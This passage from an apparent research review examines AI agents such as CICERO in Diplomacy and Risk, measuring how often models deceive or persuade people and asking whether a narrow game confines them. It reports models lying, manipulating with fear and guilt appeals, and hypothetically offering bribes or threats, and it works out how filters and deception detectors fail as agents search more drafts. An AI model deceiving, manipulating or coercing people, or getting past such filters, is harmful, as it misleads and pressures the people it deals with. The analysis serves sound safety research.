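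Success with fake commands is therefore evidence about the security of language models, and almost none about how persuasive they would be to a person. The results for lies and apologies are also limited to AI recipients, specifically one small model. Mukobi et al., Guan et al. and Duffy et al. all ran their games entirely between programs. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2026), the published version of the Duffy study, confirms in its ethics statement that every conversation was between AIs.

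### How models write compared with people

In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared the negotiating tactics of models and humans. They took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three small models write a reply to the last message in each. Another model then checked both the human messages and the replies for the eight tactics described earlier.

For each negotiation, a tactic scored 1 if it was present and 0 if not, divided by the number of sentences. Averaging these scores gives a list of eight numbers for each model, **m**, and another for the humans, **h**. The distance between their styles is

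‖**m** − **h**‖ = √(Σₖ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²).

Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, was closest to the humans. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was furthest from them. It differed most in how it talked about moves and shared information. All three models fell short of the humans on reassurance and personal thoughts.

Dividing by the number of sentences makes this distance hard to interpret. The same compliment scores 0.5 in a person's two-sentence message but 0.1 in a model's ten-sentence message, so a model can look less human simply because it writes more. The team also compared the angle between the two lists, which depends on the mix of tactics and is less sensitive to length.

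People teased, hedged and complained in their messages. One wrote, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you." The models tended to write confident proposals with stock expressions of partnership. Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the player gained supply centers. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to the human one, particularly in rapport, compliments and apologies, but less so in reassurance and personal thoughts.

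Nobody received these replies, and the models played no games. The study can't show whether a more human style would win more support from people, or whether larger models have the same weaknesses.

### Games against people

O'Neill and colleagues tested language models against people, but in their version of Risk. Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three models. The six models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the strongest available in early 2026, and some much weaker ones. The researchers then had models play other models from the same starting positions.

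| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Conversations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

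With four players, an even share of wins would be 25%. People won much more often than that, and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. They walked away from more talks than the models did and conceded much less in the deals they made.

People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the mixed models is small enough to be chance. The paper's summary omits this distinction and calls people significantly less reliable than the models. Gemini kept the most agreements but also deceived its partners more often than the mixed models did. Counting only broken promises would have made it look like the most honest player, because an agent can keep its promises while misleading others about its objective.

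The deception figures come from the games among models, so they don't measure how often the models deceived people. Their one advantage over Duffy and colleagues' diary is that a plan to mislead would be on record before the misleading began. When an agent opens a conversation in this game, it first writes a private plan of up to three sentences, which the harness shows to it again before each message.

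In games among language models, an agent that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for one that could not. Part of the gap came from the second agent being left out of the others' deals, as in the tests with a silent CICERO.

The effect of the models' words on people is harder to judge. The researchers didn't ask people for their plans before each conversation, so they couldn't count how often a model talked someone into a new move. Promises of troops are a rough substitute. Models promised troops to people in about one of every three deals, while people promised troops to models in about one of every sixteen. By that measure, people got more from the models than the models got from people. However, the software counted only explicit commitments, so it would have missed a person who wrote "I'll help you out" without naming a number.

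## Does a narrow game confine an agent that can talk to people?

The experiments so far measured an agent's influence inside a game, by the orders that players changed or the troops they promised. They don't settle whether that influence stays inside the game. The doubt rests on a short argument:

1. People consider a game-playing agent safe because its actions can change only the game.
2. An agent that negotiates also acts by sending messages, and messages can change what people do.
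3. People can act outside the game.
4. An agent's narrow domain therefore does not by itself limit its effects to the game.

The premise that a narrow game confines an agent is roughly true of chess, where a program can't use its moves to ask the loser to do anything. The program's short list of possible actions is what protects people. They attribute that protection to its narrow subject because narrowness and confinement happen to go together in chess.

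Some direct evidence supports the claim that messages change what people do, though only within Diplomacy. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, about 11% of CICERO's suggestions to people led them to change their orders to match.

People can act outside the game, but a request from France for support into Burgundy gives them no reason to do so. The argument therefore establishes only that a narrow game does not guarantee confinement. The claim that such an agent is dangerous also requires the premise that it is likely to send messages that change what people do outside the game in ways that matter. Most of the disagreement about CICERO's wider significance concerns this premise.

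### The case that CICERO stayed in the game

CICERO's design gives good reason to reject the extra premise. Its goal and value function covered only the board, so they gave no weight to a player's money, vote or friendship. Its intents listed only legal orders. Its language model was not trained on the results of its games, so it received no reward for affecting anyone's life. Even the value filter took into account only the orders the recipient would give.

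So no part of CICERO searched for ways to influence people outside the game. If a message had such an effect, it was accidental, as also happens when people play one another.

In the supplement to Meta's CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that potential manipulation through CICERO's intents was "limited to plans in a board game". That is accurate, but it applies only to the part of a message that the planner chose. The language model supplied the tone, the reasons and any remarks on other subjects. In the same passage, they mention defrauding someone of money as a possible misuse of the technique and call for more research before anyone uses it in real applications.

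Meta defended CICERO again in May 2024, after Park and colleagues published their charges of deception in a journal. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta did not contest the charges but said that CICERO was "purely a research project", that the models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", and that the company had no plans to use the research in its products.

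The lack of a product does limit the agent's influence, because it can't influence people it never meets, and CICERO played with only 82 people in its league. The claim about training is less accurate, because CICERO's language model was trained on internet text before any Diplomacy data. Meta's plans also don't bind anyone else, and Meta (2022) released the code for other researchers to build on.

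Some forum users were unworried for a different reason. The commenter who compared CICERO's broken promises to those of a computer opponent in *Civilization* also argued that its deceit would hardly carry over to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a forum post, argues with low confidence that CICERO contained no new insight that markedly advanced deception or persuasion. Its author was more inclined to worry about the culture of AI companies, though perhaps no more about Meta than about any other large project.

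Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's coauthors, also doubted CICERO's ability to deceive. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he said that CICERO was good because it chose the right moves, and that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

These are reasonable judgments about *transfer*, or whether CICERO's skills would work in another task. The argument above concerns *reach*, which is whom and what CICERO could affect while it played Diplomacy. An agent with no transferable skill can still upset a player or tell them something false about the world. May's remark is relevant to reach, since an unconvincing agent has less influence on the people it talks to, but it describes one system from 2022.

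### Why a goal on the board may not be enough

CICERO had at least one unplanned effect beyond the board. It told a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which gave the player false information about who was writing to them. This is enough to support the argument's conclusion, but it is weak evidence of danger because accidents like this have no common aim and are unlikely to combine into a larger effect.

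CICERO's knowledge was also broader than its goal. Its language model had learned from human players to talk about personal life and other games. A larger model trained on more text would also have learned how payments work and what frightens people.

A more serious objection is that an agent whose goal concerns only the board can still pursue it by means outside the game. The value filter scored a message by how the recipient's orders would change, regardless of why. If England supports France because France offered it £20, that support is worth exactly as much as support won with a good plan.

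Suppose CICERO, playing France, expects a score of 0.17 with English support and 0.14 without it. A plain request has a 30% chance of success and an offer of £20 has an 80% chance (the numbers are invented). The expected scores are

plain request: 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.149

offer of £20: 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.164.

The offer scores higher, and the calculation doesn't include the £20 as a cost. An agent with a broader goal, such as also managing a budget, would at least have counted the money as a loss. In this respect a goal limited to the board is worse than a broader one, because the agent gives no weight to anything off the board.

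Human players have discovered such methods. *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy*, a hobby article, describes one who reportedly demanded a cash deposit from his neighbors as a guarantee of good behavior. It also repeats an allegation that another threatened to fill an issue of his magazine with attacks on a player's character unless that player handed over some supply centers.

Outside pressure is useful in Diplomacy because promises inside the game don't bind anyone. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* gives the example of the Key Lepanto, an opening that would help both Italy and Austria but requires Austria to let Italian troops into its territory. Austria usually refuses, since nothing would stop Italy from keeping what it took. A contract enforceable outside the game would solve this problem. The post also describes a game its author won with such a contract, losing a friend as a result.

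CICERO was unlikely to find these methods because it searched so little. If its language model would write a cash offer once in 100,000 drafts, the chance that at least one appears among *n* drafts is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

CICERO writes eight drafts, so its chance of finding at least one such offer is 0.008%, and its value filter would then choose at random among the five drafts it kept. An agent that wrote 100,000 drafts and sent the best would have a 63% chance of finding one. Training the language model on its results could make such offers common without so many drafts.

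The search also needs a way to predict whether the offer would work. CICERO predicted people's reactions with a model trained on past games. Cash offers were presumably rare in those games, so the model might not have predicted any advantage from making one. This was a further, unintended safeguard. It would disappear if the agent learned from the reactions of real people, or predicted them with a large language model trained on text about bribery.

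### Four messages that go beyond the board

Four possible messages show what constrained CICERO. Its goal ruled out none of them. Its planner could not specify any of them, because an intent contains only orders, but it also could not stop the language model from adding one. The constraints from the rules, the filters and the circumstances of the game varied by message.

| Message | Rules | Filters | Other obstacles |
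| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Support me and I'll send you £20" | The official rules let players say anything; site rules are stricter | Blocked links and e-mail addresses, but not clearly the offer itself | CICERO had no money |
| "Give me Belgium or I'll tell the forum you cheat" | Official rules as above; site rules may not cover it | Blocked insults, but a polite threat could pass | CICERO could not post on a forum |
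| "Help me now and I'll help you next game" | Some sites ban it | Blocked phrases such as "previous game", but could miss other wordings | Players could not see one another's usernames |
| "Sorry, I was on the phone with my girlfriend" | Lying is part of the game | Blocked some personal remarks but missed this one | None |

webDiplomacy, the site where CICERO played, bars people from joining public games with players they know from elsewhere. Its *Rulebook* explains that such players could ally for reasons outside the game, and the same reasoning would count against a cash offer. Playdiplomacy, another site, is more explicit. Its *Site Rules* ban exchanging favors across games and threatening to retaliate in a future game for something that happened in the current one.

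Sites have these rules partly because some people would otherwise use such methods. *On Metagaming* guesses that one player in seven, or one per game, prefers to play without restrictions.

Rules about speech don't confine an agent the way rules about orders do. If CICERO orders an army in Paris to move to Moscow, the software ignores the order. But if it sends England a forbidden threat, the message arrives, and a moderator can ban the account only after England has read it. Bans weren't part of CICERO's score, so the prospect of one would not have stopped it from sending the threat.

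CICERO's inability to pay people, post on a forum or return a favor also mattered little. It couldn't have followed through on an offer or threat to do these things, but a person who believed the threat could still be frightened, and might even send money first if the message asked for it. The league's anonymity was a better safeguard against promises about later games, because a player who couldn't find out who had played France would have no way to claim the favor.

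Only the girlfriend story is known to have reached a player. The best protection against the other three was probably that people on webDiplomacy seldom wrote such things, so a model imitating them would seldom write them either.

### The same game with different channels

A thought experiment can separate the effect of a narrow goal from the effect of the channel. In it, several agents play Diplomacy against people for the same score, with the same value function and method of choosing orders, and differ only in how they communicate.

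An agent that can only send orders can annoy people or hint at an alliance with an odd support order, but it can't mention money. If it can also send formal contracts, it can promise England support into Burgundy and break the promise, as Kramár and colleagues' Deviators did. England may be angry with whoever is playing France, but the agent can still request only orders.

If the designers replace the contracts with filtered English like CICERO's, the agent can express any of the four messages in the table, though it rarely will. If they also remove the filters, more of these messages will get through, but the ones that work won't get through more often than the ones that don't.

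Finally, suppose we train the agent's wording on whether the agent wins. Messages that get people to cooperate become more common, whatever they are about. If players occasionally give up a center after a threat, the training will favor threats. The goal is still a score in Diplomacy, as it was for the agent that could send only orders. All the agents have an equally narrow subject and goal, so narrowness can't explain why their reach differs.

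This last step depends on who the agent trains with. Copies of the agent have no use for £20, so offering money wouldn't help it win in self-play unless the copies had learned to respond to such offers. Lewis and colleagues' agents, which trained against simulated partners, picked up habits that irritated real people. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model on profit alone, and its messages stayed bland. So training an agent to win removes the reason to expect bribes and threats to stay rare, but it doesn't inevitably produce them.

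An agent that plans in ordinary language could reach the same point without any training. Duffy and colleagues ask each model for a negotiation summary, which can include any plan the model can put into words, such as "offer Italy money".

### How well current models persuade people

CICERO's modest success with suggestions is a poor guide to what newer models can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main task, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

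The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a big international tournament. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. After practicing against the AI that beat them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

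Once the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better or worse than the coached ones. Without those limits, it sent 294 words within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

That result matters for Diplomacy because messages are short and CICERO's games allowed five minutes of talk per turn. These limits would remove much of the advantage an agent gets from sending a lot of information quickly. The agent might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and so more persuasive than the opponents most players are used to.

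Another of the experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring if the worry is about lasting beliefs, but less so if it is about a single act, such as sending money or giving an order, which takes a minute and may be impossible to undo.

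Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. The models had instructions to hide this aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and e-mail address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

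Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other method and increased signing the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. This is relevant to an agent like CICERO, which predicted what people would do and had no model of what they believed. An agent that selects messages by their effect on behavior doesn't need to change anyone's mind first. However, the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the study is better evidence that AI can prompt people to act on their views than that it can make them act against those views.

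Models may also use questionable methods without being told to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the instructions called for manipulative tactics. Another didn't mention them and prohibited deceiving people or inventing facts.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. These rates are approximate because another language model counted the tactics. The model changed views on policy more than a set of written cards did, both with and without that instruction, and its effects in the two cases did not differ significantly.

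Together these studies strongly support the premise that an AI's messages can change what people do outside a game. But the acts required little of the participants, who were paid to take part in the conversations, and the experimenters gave the models their aims. None of the studies tests whether an agent pursuing a goal in a game would look for help outside it, so the extra premise remains a prediction about agents with stronger search than CICERO's.

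### What different remedies would limit

A designer has several options for keeping an agent within the game while it negotiates with people, and they act at different points between the agent and the player.

| Remedy | What it limits | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure that the sender is an AI | False beliefs about who is writing | Offers, threats and lies about anything else |
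| Warnings to the recipient | How far people rely on a suspicious message | Messages the detector can't assess, or that people believe anyway |
| Filters | Which drafts the agent can send | Anything the filter fails to recognize |
| A restricted vocabulary | What the agent can express at all | False promises about orders |

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues recommend laws that require companies to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. A player who knew that France was a program would not have believed its story about a girlfriend. Disclosure might also make people doubt a promise of cash.

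But a label doesn't seem to make a message much less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The arguments raised support by nearly 10 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

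Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labeled as human-written. Unlike a neutral expert, a Diplomacy opponent also has a stake in what the reader does, and the reader may be more careful once they know the opponent is an AI. The people who knew they were playing against CICERO distrusted it.

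People may need help to spot falsehoods. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. A warning system could help, but the detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built for Diplomacy would miss most messages about things outside the game, because it works by estimating the value of orders.

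Suppose France offers England £20 for support that would lower England's expected score from 0.15 to 0.14. The offer's *bait*, the detector's measure of how tempting it is, would be 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.01. On the board, this is a poor offer rather than one that is too good to be true, and the detector doesn't count the money that makes it attractive. The detector would have nothing to calculate for a false excuse, which proposes no orders. Even in the human games the team used, only about a third of the lies that players marked (286 of 842) were mainly about moves.

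A filter can block a message before anyone reads it, but it protects less as the agent searches through more drafts. Suppose a filter catches 95% of cash offers. If one in 100,000 of the language model's drafts is a cash offer, one in 2 million will be an offer that passes the filter. An agent that picks the best of 2 million drafts then has a 63% chance of finding one, the same chance it had with 100,000 drafts and no filter. Training makes the problem harder, because the agent can learn which wordings pass.

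A filter that allowed only certain subjects might work better than one that blocked a list of phrases. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' simulated games, CICERO did no worse with such a filter than when it wrote freely. But people may be less willing than copies of CICERO to ally with someone who never makes small talk. The filter could also let threats through, since a message about an alliance can include one.

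A restricted vocabulary is the only one of these remedies that would exclude all four messages by design. DAIDE's formal language, without its free-text level, has no words for money, a forum or somebody's girlfriend. More search wouldn't help the agent get around this, because the language contains no way to express these things. Software could translate each formal proposal into a fixed English sentence so people wouldn't have to learn the code.

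This restriction would remove most of what makes full-press Diplomacy interesting to study. The agent could no longer explain a plan, answer an objection or repair a friendship after an attack, but it could still promise to support England and then attack it.
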